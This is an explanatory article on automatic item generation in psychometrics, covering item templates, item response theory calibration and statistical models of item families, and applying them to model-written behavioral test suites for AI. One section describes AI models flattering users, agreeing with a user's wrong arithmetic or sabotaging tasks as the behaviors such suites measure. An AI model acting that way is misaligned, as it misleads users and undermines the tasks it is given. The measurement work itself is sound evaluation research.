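# Automatic item generation in psychometrics as a precedent for model-written AI tests

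## What automatic item generation is and why it matters for tests of AI behavior

Automatic item generation means using a computer to write test questions, from a template or, in recent years, with a language model. Psychometricians, who design and analyze educational and psychological tests, have worked on it since the late 1960s. In the classic form, a test developer writes one pattern for a question and lists the values its changeable parts can take, and a program combines them. One pattern can yield hundreds or thousands of questions with almost no further work.

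Generating a thousand questions with a program does not show whether they are equally hard. If they are not, two students who know the same amount can get different scores because the program gave one of them easier questions. To measure difficulty, developers need answers from real people, and collecting those answers is the slow and expensive part of test-making that they hoped to shorten.

AI developers face the same problem. They have language models write large sets of scenarios in which another model might, for example, flatter a user or sabotage a task, and they count how often it does so. These scenarios are cheap to produce, but usually nobody has measured whether some prompt the behavior more readily than others.

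### A word problem and its siblings

An item is one question or task on a test, together with a rule for scoring the test-taker's response. *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves, 2008) uses a sixth-grade mathematics item that asks for the side length of a square lawn, given that Ann paid $1,525 to have it planted at $45 per square meter. A pupil divides to get the area, about 33.9 square meters, then takes the square root and picks 5.8 from four options.

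An item model is a template with fixed and variable parts from which a program can generate many items. In Gierl and colleagues' template for this problem, Ann's payment can be $1,525, $1,600 or $1,675 and the price can be $30 or $40 per square meter, while the wording and the square shape stay fixed. The program computes the wrong options by adding 1 to the right answer, subtracting 1 from it and adding 1.5 to it. Three payments and two prices make six items. All the items that one item model produces form an item family, and any two items in a family are siblings.

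The payment and the price are incidentals, features that the developer expects can vary without changing the difficulty. Names and settings are typical incidentals, so Ann could become Omar, and the lawn a carpet. A radical is a feature that the developer varies to change the difficulty. Gierl and colleagues also built a version in which the lawn may be circular and the question asks for its radius. Shape is a radical here because a pupil given a circular lawn has to recall a different area formula and divide by pi before taking the square root. Adding shape doubles the family to twelve items.

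Siblings that are equivalent in content and in statistical behavior are called isomorphs, though the literature uses the word somewhat loosely. Gierl and colleagues use it for siblings that a developer intends to be equally hard, whereas Gierl and Lai (2013), in *Using Automated Processes to Generate Test Items*, use it for siblings whose measured properties are comparable. A developer can write a family to meet the first definition, but only data can show that it meets the second. Incidentals have a similar problem. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (2026) still defines them as "assumed not to influence" an item's parameters. Ann's lawn shows how this assumption can fail. At $40 per square meter, $1,600 gives an area of exactly 40 square meters, while at $30 per square meter, $1,525 gives 50.83. A pupil working by hand may well find the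 round number easier, in which case a supposed incidental has acted as a small radical.

Testers settle such questions by calibration, which means estimating the difficulty and related properties of an item, or of a whole family of items, from real responses. These responses often come from a field trial, in which test-takers answer new items before the items count towards anyone's score.

### How testers put a number on difficulty

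The share of people who get an item right is a poor measure of its difficulty, because it depends on who took the test. An item that 80% of a strong class answers correctly may be harder than one that 60% of a weak class answers correctly. Item response theory separates the two influences. It models the probability of a given response from the test-taker's level on whatever the test measures and from a few numbers that describe the item. In the two-parameter logistic model, whose structure van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, traces to work by Frederic Lord in 1952, the formula is

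P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that the test-taker succeeds, and θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability. The item's difficulty, b, is the ability level at which a test-taker has an even chance of success, because the exponent is zero when θ equals b. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. Harris (1989), in *Comparison of 1-, 2-, and 3-Parameter IRT Models*, gives −3 to +3 as the usual range of difficulties when the average ability is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The item's discrimination, a, is how sharply it separates test-takers just above its difficulty from those just below. The curve of P against θ has a slope of a/4 where θ equals b.

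Suppose three siblings of the lawn problem turn out to have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all three have a discrimination of 1, and a pupil of average ability (θ = 0) attempts them all.

| Sibling | b | exp(−a(θ − b)) | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1 | 0.37 | 73% |
| Middling | 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Hard | 1 | 2.72 | 27% |

This pupil would score about seven out of ten on questions like the easy sibling and fewer than three out of ten on questions like the hard one. With a discrimination of 2, the gap would widen to 88% correct versus 12%. Testers can measure how much siblings differ by the within-family spread, the standard deviation of their true difficulties. It is about 0.8 for these three siblings and zero for perfect isomorphs. The spread is defined by true difficulty because estimates vary even among identical items, since each estimate is based on a limited number of answers.

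Two other versions of the model are in common use. The one-parameter version gives every item the same discrimination and is equivalent to the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Few real tests meet that condition, Harris writes, but under it the number of correct answers contains everything the data can tell about a person's ability. The three-parameter version, which Allan Birnbaum introduced in 1968, allows for guessing:

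P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here c is the chance that someone with very low ability succeeds. The lawn problem has four options, so c might be around 0.25, and then a pupil whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time. Defining difficulty as the ability that gives an even chance of success therefore works only if guessing is ignored. Real guessing is also not purely random; van der Linden reports that estimates of c tend to be slightly below one divided by the number of options.

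Published discrimination values need careful reading because Harris's formulas multiply a by 1.7, a convention that brings the curve close to an older model. With that constant, the three siblings would have success rates of 85%, 50% and 15%. Van der Linden considers the constant a relic that mostly causes misunderstanding.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If two schools answer different sets of lawn problems, each calibration produces its own scale, and nobody can tell whether one school's pupils were weaker or its questions harder. Testers address this by including anchor items, whose properties are known, in several tests so that all the scores are on one scale.

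Calibrating items takes many responses. Harris puts the minimum at about 1,000 test-takers for LOGIST, a popular calibration program of the 1980s, and about 200 for a simpler program that fitted only the Rasch model. At those rates, a thousand generated items, each calibrated separately, would need between 200,000 and a million responses. Isomorphs could reduce that number, because if siblings really are equivalent, a developer can calibrate one and apply the result to the rest. Gierl and colleagues list this among the key benefits of the method, since items from a calibrated parent would then need little or no field trial. Gierl and Lai are more guarded. They hold that somebody must still evaluate the properties of generated items, and that when a field trial of thousands is out of reach, statistical models can estimate those properties as the program generates the items. How far either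 shortcut can be trusted depends on the within-family spread, which is an empirical question for each family.

### From item forms to language models

John Bormuth usually gets credit for the idea of generating test items by rule, which he set out in 1969. Hively, Patterson and Page (1968) had published a system for doing this a year earlier, in *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests*. Their templates, called item forms, together defined a universe of possible arithmetic questions. Neither approach spread far. Haladyna (1990), in *Advances in Item Design*, credits such theories with reducing the quirks of individual item writers and covering a subject systematically, but finds that their laborious rules limited their use.

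Simpler methods replaced them in the 1980s. LaDuca and colleagues wrote about item models in 1986, and Haladyna recommended a similar method, the item shell. To make a shell, a teacher takes a question that has worked well, removes its content and keeps the sentence structure. In Haladyna's example, the teacher starts with a question about the annual interest on a $10,000 car loan at 8.5% and replaces the amount and the rate.

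Several laboratories were by then developing tests from generated items. They presented their work at a conference that a US Air Force laboratory organized with the Educational Testing Service, the American organization that produces the Graduate Record Examination. The papers became a book, *Item generation for test development* (Irvine and Kyllonen, 2002), whose publisher promised that the technology would, within the next decade, revolutionize the way testers construct and deliver tests. A second collection, *Automatic Item Generation Theory and Practice* (Gierl and Haladyna, 2013), covers the design of item models and the statistics of the items they produce, and ends with a chapter on obstacles. That same year, Gierl and Lai wrote that researchers and testing programs had created millions of items, in subjects from school mathematics to nursing and architecture. But Circi, Hicks and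 Sikali (2023) reviewed the field in *Automatic item generation* and still found too little application in educational assessment.

The demand for automatic item generation came mostly from exam programs. A paper exam happens on a fixed day, so its questions can stay secret until then. Computer-based exams can be taken throughout the year, and candidates can pass questions on to people who haven't yet taken the exam, so developers have to keep replacing them. Adaptive tests, in which the computer chooses each question based on the answers so far, need the most new questions. Gierl and Lai cite an estimate that a 40-question adaptive exam held twice a year needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions, or items. They also cite an estimate that each item written in the traditional way costs $1,500 to $2,500, which puts the bank at $3 million to $5 million. A program that can afford only a small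 bank shows each item to more people, which makes a stolen item more valuable. In *Technology and Testing*, Drasgow, Luecht and Bennett (2006) complained that developers treated each item as "hand-crafted", as though nobody had ever written one like it.

Language models changed automatic item generation around 2020. Researchers had already trained smaller neural networks to write questions, but this took much effort and gave rather basic results, according to *Using Large Language Models for Automatic Item Generation* (Muszyński, Plisiecki and colleagues). Models such as GPT-3 could write usable material from a short prompt, and by 2025 there was enough research for Tan, Armoush and colleagues to publish *A review of automatic item generation techniques leveraging large language models*.

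The change matters for calibration because a template explicitly lists what varies. The template for Ann's problem records that her payment has three values and the price has two, so an analyst can later check whether either affects the success rate. A developer who asks a language model for fifty problems like Ann's lawn gets fifty texts that may differ in length, vocabulary, number of steps and awkwardness of the arithmetic, with no record of which differences were supposed to be harmless. The prompt replaces the item model but leaves most of the incidentals and radicals unnamed.

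### From exam items to AI scenarios

A behavioral suite is a set of scenarios that measures how often an AI model shows a given behavior. A suite that tests whether a model agrees with users' mistakes might include a scenario in which a user wrongly says that the side of Ann's lawn is 6.8 meters, mentions having checked it twice, and asks for confirmation. A second language model can play the user, and a third can act as judge, reading the transcript to decide whether the tested model went along with the error. One run of one scenario with one AI model is a rollout. The elicitation rate is the share of rollouts in which the judge finds the behavior. In Anthropic's tool Bloom, which has language models write such scenarios, a rollout counts when its behavior score passes a set threshold.

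The parts of an exam map onto the parts of a suite as follows.

| Exam | Behavioral suite |
|---|---|
| Item | Scenario, with instructions for the judge |
| Test-taker | AI model |
| Ability (θ) | Strength of the model's tendency towards the behavior |
| Difficulty (b) | How strongly a model must lean towards the behavior to show it half the time |
| Item model | Template or prompt from which the generator writes scenarios |
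| Share of correct answers | Elicitation rate |

Item response theory applies to tendencies as well as abilities. The *Assessment Glossary* from NCME, the American professional body for educational measurement, defines θ as a test-taker's level on "the ability or trait" being measured. It describes item curves as showing the probability of a certain response, which is usually but not necessarily a correct one.

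The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI behavior. Suppose three sibling scenarios about the lawn have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. In the easiest, the user is upset and has already handed in the homework, so even a model with a weak tendency to agree will often do so. In the hardest, the user asks neutrally and invites correction. A model with θ = 0 will have elicitation rates of 73%, 50% and 27%. Two developers who each drew a single sibling could publish very different figures for the same model. A developer who generated fresh scenarios for each new version of a model could see the rate fall from 73% to 27% and mistake the change in scenarios for an improvement in the model.

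AI developers can repeat a test item more easily than exam boards can. People remember questions, so, as van der Linden points out, testers can rarely get more than one response from the same person to the same item without changing that person's ability. An AI model without memory between runs starts each rollout afresh. A developer can therefore run one scenario a hundred times, estimate its elicitation rate for that model directly, with a standard error of at most five percentage points, and then compare sibling scenarios without an item response model.

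Estimating difficulty on a scale that holds across models is harder. Classic calibration needs hundreds of test-takers with a range of ability, and few developers have 200 distinct AI models. Harris also notes that the estimation procedure breaks down for an item that everybody or nobody gets right. This is a minor problem in a school exam, but it may be the normal case in a test suite for a rare and dangerous behavior, since most scenarios might not elicit the behavior from any model.

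Scoring is also less reliable. A formula gives the answer to the lawn problem, but a judge model has to interpret a conversation and can get it wrong, so a scenario may look hard because the judge misses subtle instances of the behavior.

Finally, all three logistic models assume that a single trait underlies the responses, which Harris considers rarely if ever true in realistic testing. In the lawn scenario, an AI model may confirm the figure of 6.8 meters because it tends to agree with users, or because it has miscalculated the square root. If some siblings involve harder arithmetic than others, their elicitation rates will differ for a reason unrelated to flattery.

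## How test developers turn a question into a template

Test developers usually start a template from one existing question, which they call the parent item. They list the values that each changeable part can take and write constraints, which are rules that exclude certain combinations or compute one value from others. The question about Ann's lawn needed hardly any constraints because any payment and any price give a sensible problem, but many questions need them to keep the intended answer correct.

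### A map-scale question from the GRE

Bejar, Lawless and colleagues (2003), in *A Feasibility Study of On-the-Fly Item Generation in Adaptive Testing*, built 147 item models from the quantitative section of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE). One of their parent items is a quantitative comparison, which shows one quantity in Column A and another in Column B. The test-taker decides which is larger, or answers that they are equal or that there is not enough information to tell. In this item, 1 centimeter on a map represents 30 kilometers. Column A is the distance on the map between two cities that are 2,000 kilometers apart, and Column B is 60 centimeters. Dividing 2,000 by 30 gives about 66.7 centimeters, so Column A is greater.

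The item model has two kinds of variable. String variables hold text, here the units: inches or centimeters on the map, miles or kilometers on the ground. Integer variables hold whole numbers. The map scale can be 30, 60 or 90, and the real distance can be 2,000 or 4,000. The number in Column B is an integer too, but nobody chooses it. The program computes it in three steps:

1. It divides the real distance by the scale and drops everything after the decimal point. For the parent item, 2,000 / 30 becomes 66.
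2. It divides the result by 10 and again drops the remainder, so 66 becomes 6.
3. It multiplies by 10, which gives 60, the number in the parent item.

The effect is to round the true map distance down to the nearest ten. These are all the numerical versions that the model allows:

| Scale | Real distance | Column A (true map distance) | Column B (computed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,000 | 66.7 | 60 |
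| 60 | 2,000 | 33.3 | 30 |
| 90 | 2,000 | 22.2 | 20 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 133.3 | 130 |
| 60 | 4,000 | 66.7 | 60 |
| 90 | 4,000 | 44.4 | 40 |

Rounding down cannot make Column B larger than Column A. The two would be equal if the division gave an exact multiple of ten, but that cannot happen here because all three scales are multiples of 3 and neither distance is, so the division always leaves a remainder. If the developers had also allowed a scale of 50, the program would have computed 2,000 / 50 = 40 and put 40 in Column B, making "equal" the correct answer. The six rows make twelve siblings across two systems of units, provided that inches always go with miles, as they do in the published examples.

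The constraint ensures that the intended answer is correct, but it does less to keep the difficulty constant. In five of the six rows, Column A is 11% larger than Column B. In the row with a scale of 30 and a distance of 4,000, it is less than 3% larger, and a test-taker who estimates 4,000 / 30 as "about 130" may well choose "equal". Because every sibling has the same answer, a candidate who learns the answer to one from a friend also knows the answer to the other eleven.

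Bejar and colleagues chose parent items from a pool of 408 in PowerPrep, a GRE practice program, picking those that the adaptive test was likely to show most often. They left out parents that would have produced only a few siblings, and sets of questions about a shared table or chart, because making their variants look credible would have taken too much work. Experienced test developers then wrote possible siblings by hand and judged how much they varied in content and how hard they looked. The team wanted siblings to vary somewhat in content but very little in difficulty, and dropped item models that did not meet this standard. Each remaining model took its difficulty, discrimination and guessing values from its parent, adjusted for the possibility that siblings differ somewhat.

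### The three-step method

The GRE template does not record why the scale can be 60 but not 50, so a developer who later wanted to add values would have to work that out again. In Gierl and Lai's method, which Tan and colleagues describe as the most widely used way of generating items from templates, experts write down such reasoning before any items are generated.

Subject experts first produce a cognitive model, a simplified description of the knowledge and reasoning that a person needs to solve the problem. Developers then write an item model, a template with slots for the content that varies. Finally, a program fills the slots with every combination that the cognitive model permits. *Developing a Framework and Demonstrating a Systematic Process for Generating Medical Test Items* (Lai, 2013) also starts with the cognitive model, which makes it easier to see where the slots and constraints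 come from. Gierl and Lai's 2013 guide presents the item model first.

Gierl and Lai's example is a medical licensing question. A 24-year-old man has a tender, firm lump in his left groin, which appeared suddenly two hours ago while he was lifting a piano. The candidate chooses the best next step from four options, including immediate hernia repair and ice packs. Two practicing physicians, both experienced item writers, described the information they would use to answer the question.

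In Lai's account of such interviews, the experts first name the general problem and the scenarios it covers. They then list the features that distinguish the scenarios and say how each feature depends on the scenario. Grouping the features by source, such as the patient's story, the physical examination and the laboratory results, prompts the experts to think of features they missed.

The physicians distinguished four scenarios for hernias. The hernia can be stuck but painless, stuck and painful, strangulated (its blood supply is cut off) or reducible (a doctor can push it back in). A strangulated hernia comes with severe pain, redness and a raised white blood cell count. One that is stuck but painless has typically been there for months or years.

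The resulting item model has seven slots: age, sex, pain, location, onset, physical findings and white blood cell count. Age, sex and location can vary freely. The other four have to change together, in four fixed scenarios, so that no patient has had a painless lump for several months but has the blood count of someone who needs urgent surgery. Eight ages, two sexes, four locations and four scenarios make 256 items, the number that Gierl and Lai's program, IGOR, generated. Combining all the listed values freely would have produced more than 8,000 texts, most of them describing implausible patients.

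Unlike the map template, the hernia template has a right answer that changes with the scenario. The keyed answer is hernia repair for the strangulated case and ice for the stuck but painless one. The cognitive model specifies which symptoms belong together and which treatment they call for, but not how hard each scenario is. There is little reason to expect candidates to find all four scenarios equally easy to recognize, so the 256 items may be coherent without being isomorphs. Lai used the method to generate questions on hernias and on fever after surgery, but could not collect the responses needed to calibrate them.

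### Layers, or how to make siblings look less alike

The 256 hernia questions share nearly all their sentences. Gierl and Lai report that many test developers call such similar items "clones" or "Franken-items". Lai adds that developers expect coaching companies to recognize them easily, which would undermine one of the main reasons for generating items.

In a layered item model, a slot can contain other slots. An ordinary template has one layer, so its sentences are fixed and the program changes only words or numbers within them. In the layered hernia model, the top layer chooses among sentence patterns, and the layer below supplies the clinical details. One version opens with "A 50-year-old man presented with a mass" and another with "A patient complains of a mass". The wording of the examination findings and the final question also varies. Layering raised the output from 256 items to 16,384.

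Gierl and Lai measured how similar siblings were with the cosine similarity index, which compares the words in two texts. It runs from 0, when they have no words in common, to 1, when they use exactly the same words. Two three-word texts that share one word score 1/3. In random samples of 100 items from each model, the average similarity between pairs fell from 0.74 with one layer to 0.53 with two. Language can also be added as a layer. Luecht and Burke describe work that produced medical licensing questions in Canadian French and Chinese this way, though they note that translation is seldom exact.

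Layering makes difficulty harder to predict. Gierl and Lai warn that it may be impossible to calibrate layered items in advance, in which case developers would still need ordinary field trials. They suggest that text similarity might help, because a family with high average similarity and a low spread could count as isomorphs. But the similarity index counts words, and in the hernia model changing a few words can turn a minor complaint into an emergency, so two siblings can share most of their text and still require different medical knowledge.

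The extra wording can also cause errors that are hard to spot. Two of the four layered siblings that Gierl and Lai print describe the same clinical picture: mild pain for a few days since moving a piano, a tender lump that can be pushed back in, and normal laboratory results. One patient's lump is in the groin and the other's is at the navel, which should not matter under the cognitive model. Yet the keyed answer is hernia repair for one and pushing the lump back in for the other. One question asks for the "best treatment" and the other for the "best course of action", so either the developers meant the wording to change the answer or one of the keys is wrong.

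### Weak theory and strong theory

So far the templates have relied on expert judgment about which changes are harmless, an approach testers call weak theory. The developer takes a parent item that has performed well in real use, changes its surface according to guidelines and experience, and expects the siblings to behave like the parent. The approach is called weak because it explains little. The developer knows from data how difficult the map-scale question is, but not which steps in the solution produce that difficulty.

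In the strong theory approach, the developer starts with an account of the mental steps a task requires, works out which features of an item make those steps harder, and sets those features to get the difficulty the test needs. Bejar and colleagues point out that developers can use this account to write either many templates, each producing items of one predicted difficulty, or a single template whose items range from easy to hard.

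Mental rotation is a simple case. A person typically sees two drawings of three-dimensional objects and decides whether they show the same object from different angles. Bejar (1986), in *A Psychometric Analysis of a Three-Dimensional Spatial Task*, chose this task because psychologists had already studied how people do it. He gave an 80-item test to high school juniors and seniors and found that the angle between the two views strongly affected difficulty. The angle is therefore a radical with a known psychological basis, and a developer can increase it to make an item harder. *A Generative Approach to the Development of Hidden-Figure Items* (Bejar and Yocom, 1986) applied the idea to puzzles in which people look for a simple shape inside a more complicated drawing.

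Susan Embretson worked out a fuller version for matrix problems, which many intelligence tests include. A matrix problem is a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker has to infer the rules and choose the figure that completes the grid. Embretson's example in *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence* has three rules. An X gets thicker across each row, it gets bolder down each column, and each of three outer shapes appears once in every row and column.

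Embretson took the core of her theory from the psychologists Carpenter, Just and Shell, who had studied how people solve such problems. In their account, people try simple rules first and move on to more complex ones only when the simple ones fail. A problem is therefore harder if it has more rules to keep track of or if its rules are more abstract. Embretson added features that make the figures harder to see, such as overlapping, merged or distorted shapes.

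She then built the generator in stages:

1. She scored the problems in an existing test, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, on these features. The scores accounted for about 80% of the variation in difficulty.
2. She wrote 30 item structures, blueprints that each fix one combination of features, and made five items from each, using different shapes. In existing tests, the number of rules tends to go together with a certain kind of display, so nobody could tell which of them made a problem hard. Her structures were designed to separate the two.
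3. She gave the items to test-takers and estimated how much each feature contributed. Every extra rule raised the difficulty by about 0.7 on the ability scale.
4. A program called ITEMGEN1 could then pick shapes at random to fill a structure, and the structure determined the predicted difficulty.

As with the lawn, the shapes are incidentals and the number of rules is a radical, but here a theory and data support the classification. The analysis also found that merged, distorted and overlapping shapes lowered the items' discrimination, meaning their ability to tell stronger reasoners from weaker ones. A weak-theory developer would probably have missed this. Embretson notes that a developer could remove merged and distorted shapes so that the test depends less on eyesight and more on reasoning.

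### Why weak theory won

Strong theory could save a lot of field testing. According to Embretson, 30% to 50% of conventionally written items fail their field trials, often for reasons that nobody can identify. She argues that with a good enough theory, new items can go into use without a trial. Predicting an item's properties from theory is less exact than calibration, as Bejar (1996) also found in *Generative Response Modeling* when he tried to make such predictions from a psychological analysis. Embretson holds that a few extra questions per test-taker make up for the lost precision.

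The main difficulty is developing a good enough theory. Embretson writes that this takes several experiments for each kind of item. Laboratory studies often use much easier versions of a task than real tests do, so a developer may have to extend the published theory, as she did. The approach also works best for existing item types, because a new type needs further studies to establish that its scores are useful. When she wrote, her programs could generate several kinds of nonverbal puzzle but no verbal items.

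Weak theory needs much less preparation than strong theory. An exam program already has a bank of calibrated questions, and each is a possible parent for a template. Lai compares two projects. In one, eight item writers trained in weak-theory modeling wrote templates that produced 64,280 items in science, mathematics and language arts across a wide range of grades. The other, a strong-theory project, produced 10,278 items, all in two areas of a single algebra topic. The totals mean little, because adding a slot with ten values to a template multiplies its output by ten. The difference in coverage matters more, since a school or licensing exam has to test a whole curriculum.

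Lai gives two reasons why strong theory did not spread: many subjects lack a well-defined account of the knowledge involved, and developers had no general method for applying one. In 2013, Gierl and Lai wrote that developers had rarely used it, and then mostly in psychological tests, where detailed theories of a task exist. They describe their own hernia template as strong theory because it rests on a cognitive model, but that model came from two physicians describing how they would solve one question. Embretson's model came from experiments and predicts difficulty. The label therefore covers both templates whose difficulty a theory predicts and templates that only have a well-documented logic.

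Neither approach suits every subject. Lai notes that attempts to generate language arts questions have yielded few items, perhaps because many such questions depend on facts. Hardly anything in a question about a particular reading passage can change without making the question false.

Weak theory is convenient because developers don't need to know why the parent is as difficult as it is, but its main risk is that they then have to guess which changes will keep the difficulty the same. The sibling with 130 centimeters in Column B looks just like the others, so a developer would have no theoretical reason to suspect that its difficulty differs.

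### What a reviewer can check

Both weak and strong templates give reviewers a list of everything that can change. Bejar and colleagues quote an older description of item forms, the templates of the 1960s, as rules that give "an explicit description of the complete set of items that could be written". A reviewer can therefore examine a family of items without reading every one.

Reviewing a template can take much less work than reviewing the items generated from it. In *A Model-Based Method for Content Validation of Automatically Generated Test Items*, Zhang (2016) estimated how long it would take to check items one by one. If a program generates 2,000 items and three experts each read 70% of them at ten minutes an item, the review takes 700 hours, even if they find no flaws. When they do find one, somebody has to trace it back to the template, correct it there, generate new items and start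 the review again. Zhang proposed that experts review the template instead, and developed a way to reconstruct it when only the finished items are available. The method breaks each item into its fixed and variable parts and maps how the parts connect. Zhang demonstrated it on three sets of medical questions, including one on hernias. The method relies on the regular structure of items built from a template, so it would probably recover much less from questions that a language model had written freely.

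Free-form questions also need one-by-one review because any of them may contain its own mistake. To try to avoid this review while keeping the speed of a language model, Kıyak and Kononowicz (2025), in *Using a Hybrid of AI and Template-Based Method in Automatic Item Generation*, had GPT-4 write the template rather than the questions. An expert supplies a parent item and marks the parts that should vary. The model proposes values for each part and records which answer each value supports. The expert corrects the result, and ordinary software then assembles the items. The work with GPT-4 took less than ten minutes per template, while experts working alone can need hours. No students answered the resulting questions, so the study shows that the procedure is practical but does not establish the quality of the items.

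One of Kıyak and Kononowicz's templates tests whether candidates can tell a common cold from influenza. It has slots for cough, body aches, symptom duration and temperature, with three values each. Of the 81 possible combinations, only ten have all four symptoms pointing to the same illness. GPT-4 had listed a temperature of 37.5°C to 38°C as a sign of influenza, and Kıyak and Kononowicz remark that an expert might delete it to make the right answers clearer. Deleting that one line from the template removes four of the ten items. If GPT-4 had written the questions directly, a reviewer would have had to notice the doubtful temperature in each question where it appeared.

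## Statistical models of item families and simulations of unequal siblings

A reviewer who approves a template can confirm that its questions make sense and that the keyed answers are right, but not that the siblings are equally hard. Developers still have to decide how to treat siblings when they calibrate items and score answers. They can pool all the siblings as one item, treat each as a separate item, or assume that siblings resemble one another and estimate how much from the responses.

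### One item, many items or a family

Pooling requires the fewest responses. The developer gives each test-taker a randomly chosen sibling and fits a single curve to everybody's answers. By Harris's minimums, 200 to 1,000 responses would be enough for all 256 of Gierl and Lai's hernia questions. If siblings differ, the single curve fits less well, but pooling gives no estimate of how much they differ, which Bejar and colleagues consider a major shortcoming.

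Calibrating every sibling separately would give that figure, but it would take 256 times as many responses. It would also make no use of the developer's knowledge that questions from one template are probably similar.

Glas and van der Linden, in *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning* (2003), proposed a compromise between the two, which they later named the item cloning model. It treats siblings as random draws from a family distribution. For difficulty, this means

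b_ij ~ N(μ_j, τ_j²)

where b_ij is the difficulty of sibling i in family j, μ_j is the family's average difficulty, and τ_j (tau) is the within-family spread. N stands for a normal distribution, so about two thirds of the siblings have a difficulty within τ_j of the average. If τ_j is zero, the siblings are one item as far as difficulty is concerned, and if it is very large, knowing the family says almost nothing about a sibling. The full model gives discrimination and guessing the same treatment and lets the three vary together.

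The model also changes how analysts estimate the difficulty of a single sibling. Suppose a family has an average difficulty of 0 and a spread of 0.3, and a small number of answers put one sibling at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.4. That sibling may really be hard, or the people who got it may have done worse than usual by chance. The variance is 0.09 between siblings and 0.16 from estimation error, so the model places the estimate 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.16) = 36% of the way from the family average to the raw figure, at 0.36. With a spread of 1, the same answers would give 0.86. A new sibling that nobody has answered gets the family average, with the spread as its margin of error, so once a developer has calibrated the family well, new siblings need no calibration of their own.

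The spread of difficulty within a family is hard to estimate from a few siblings. Even if an analyst knew the siblings' difficulties exactly, the standard error of the estimated spread would be about half the spread with three siblings and about 16% of it with twenty. *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation* (Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden, 2011) therefore suggests assuming the same spread for all families when each has few siblings. This makes the estimate more stable, but it can hide one bad template among many good ones.

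Developers can also use the spread to judge their generator. *A Framework for the Pre-Calibration of Automatically Generated Items*, a University of Maryland dissertation, proposes a model with mean and variance parameters for this purpose and applies it to generated items that test young pupils' mathematics fluency.

### Predicting difficulty from radicals

The item cloning model describes how hard each family is without explaining why. Developers who work from strong theory, as Embretson did with matrix problems, want to predict a family's difficulty from its radicals. The standard tool is the linear logistic test model, which Fischer published in 1973. It takes the Rasch model, in which items differ only in difficulty, and makes the difficulty a weighted sum:

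b_i = β_0 + q_i1·β_1 + q_i2·β_2 + …

Here β_0 is a baseline difficulty, each q is the number of times item i uses a particular radical, and each other β is the amount that one use of its radical adds to the difficulty. For a feature that is either present or absent, q is 1 or 0.

In Ann's lawn question, suppose a square lawn with round numbers has a difficulty of −0.5, a circular shape adds 0.8, and awkward division adds 0.4 (all invented weights). The four combinations then have difficulties of −0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, and three weights describe all of them. With ten such features, eleven weights describe 1,024 combinations, including ones for which nobody has answered a question.

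In exchange, the model imposes strict assumptions. Items with the same radicals must be exactly equally hard, and a radical must add the same amount whatever else the question contains. Pupils who solve a problem in different ways must also find the radical equally hard. Analysts often relax the requirement of exact equality by adding an error term:

b_i = β_0 + q_i1·β_1 + q_i2·β_2 + … + ε_i

The standard deviation of ε (epsilon) shows how much difficulty the radicals fail to predict.

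The linear logistic test model predicts the difficulty of carefully engineered puzzles well. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reviews generators for number series, matrices, algebra word problems, mental rotation tasks and several other kinds of item. It reports correlations of 0.89 to 0.96 between the difficulties the model predicted and those estimated from responses. If the difficulties in a test have a standard deviation of 1, the prediction errors still have a standard deviation of 0.28 at a correlation of 0.96 and 0.46 at a correlation of 0.89.

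Geerlings and colleagues combined the two lines of work. In their model, a family's average difficulty is a weighted sum of its radicals, and the incidentals make siblings vary around that average. Data from one family help estimate the others because many families share radicals.

They tried the model on a children's intelligence test. In each item, a child sees one figure change into another and has to choose the option that shows a third figure changed in the same way. The test has eleven families of three items each, and 1,350 children aged 6 to 14 had taken it. According to the test's designers, items are harder when the figure has more elements or goes through more changes, such as rotations.

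Geerlings and colleagues first gave each family its own average difficulty, which amounts to the item cloning model, and estimated the variance among siblings at 0.124. They then predicted the averages of ten families from the number of changes and the number of elements alone. Each extra change or element made items harder by about 0.9. Four of the families matched one another on both numbers, so the model had to give them the same average, −1.43, although their separately estimated averages ranged from −2.12 to −0.91. With the same questions and answers, the estimated variance among siblings rose to 0.284, more than twice the first estimate.

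The increase came from errors in the theory. This model has no separate error term for a family's average, so when the radicals predict an average wrongly, the error is counted as within-family variance. Geerlings and colleagues rejected this version in favor of one with extra terms for the families that the two radicals did not explain, and the variance fell to 0.156. A large within-family variance may therefore mean that siblings differ a great deal, or that the theory of what makes families differ is poor. Giving each family its own average, as in the item cloning model, separates the two explanations.

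### Why unequal siblings flatten the curve

A developer who has calibrated only the family does not know how hard each sibling is, but still has to score the answers. For this purpose, Sinharay, Johnson and Williamson (2003), in *An Application of a Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Item Family Calibration*, introduced the family expected response function, which gives the probability that a person of a given ability correctly answers a randomly chosen sibling. They suggest that with this function, calibrating families instead of individual items might be enough. Their journal article, *Calibrating Item Families and Summarizing the Results Using Family Expected Response Functions*, explains that both calibration and scoring need models that account for the resemblance among siblings.

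The idea builds on work by Charles Lewis, who in 1985 proposed averaging an item's curve over the plausible values of its difficulty. He was concerned with a single item that too few people had answered. *Dealing with Uncertainty about Item Parameters* (Mislevy, Wingersky and Sheehan, 1994) describes how to compute such a curve. The analyst draws many plausible sets of discrimination, difficulty and guessing values, calculates the success rate each set gives at a range of abilities, and averages the rates at each ability. The analyst can then replace the averages with the closest standard curve, so that ordinary testing software can use it. The same steps work for a family, with siblings in place of plausible versions of one item.

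The average curve of a family differs from the curve of its average sibling, as the three lawn problems with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 show. The table gives success rates for a discrimination of 1, using Harris's formula with its constant of 1.7.

| Pupil's ability | Easy sibling | Middling sibling | Hard sibling | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 15% | 3% | 23% |
| 0 | 85% | 50% | 15% | 50% |
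| 1 | 97% | 85% | 50% | 77% |

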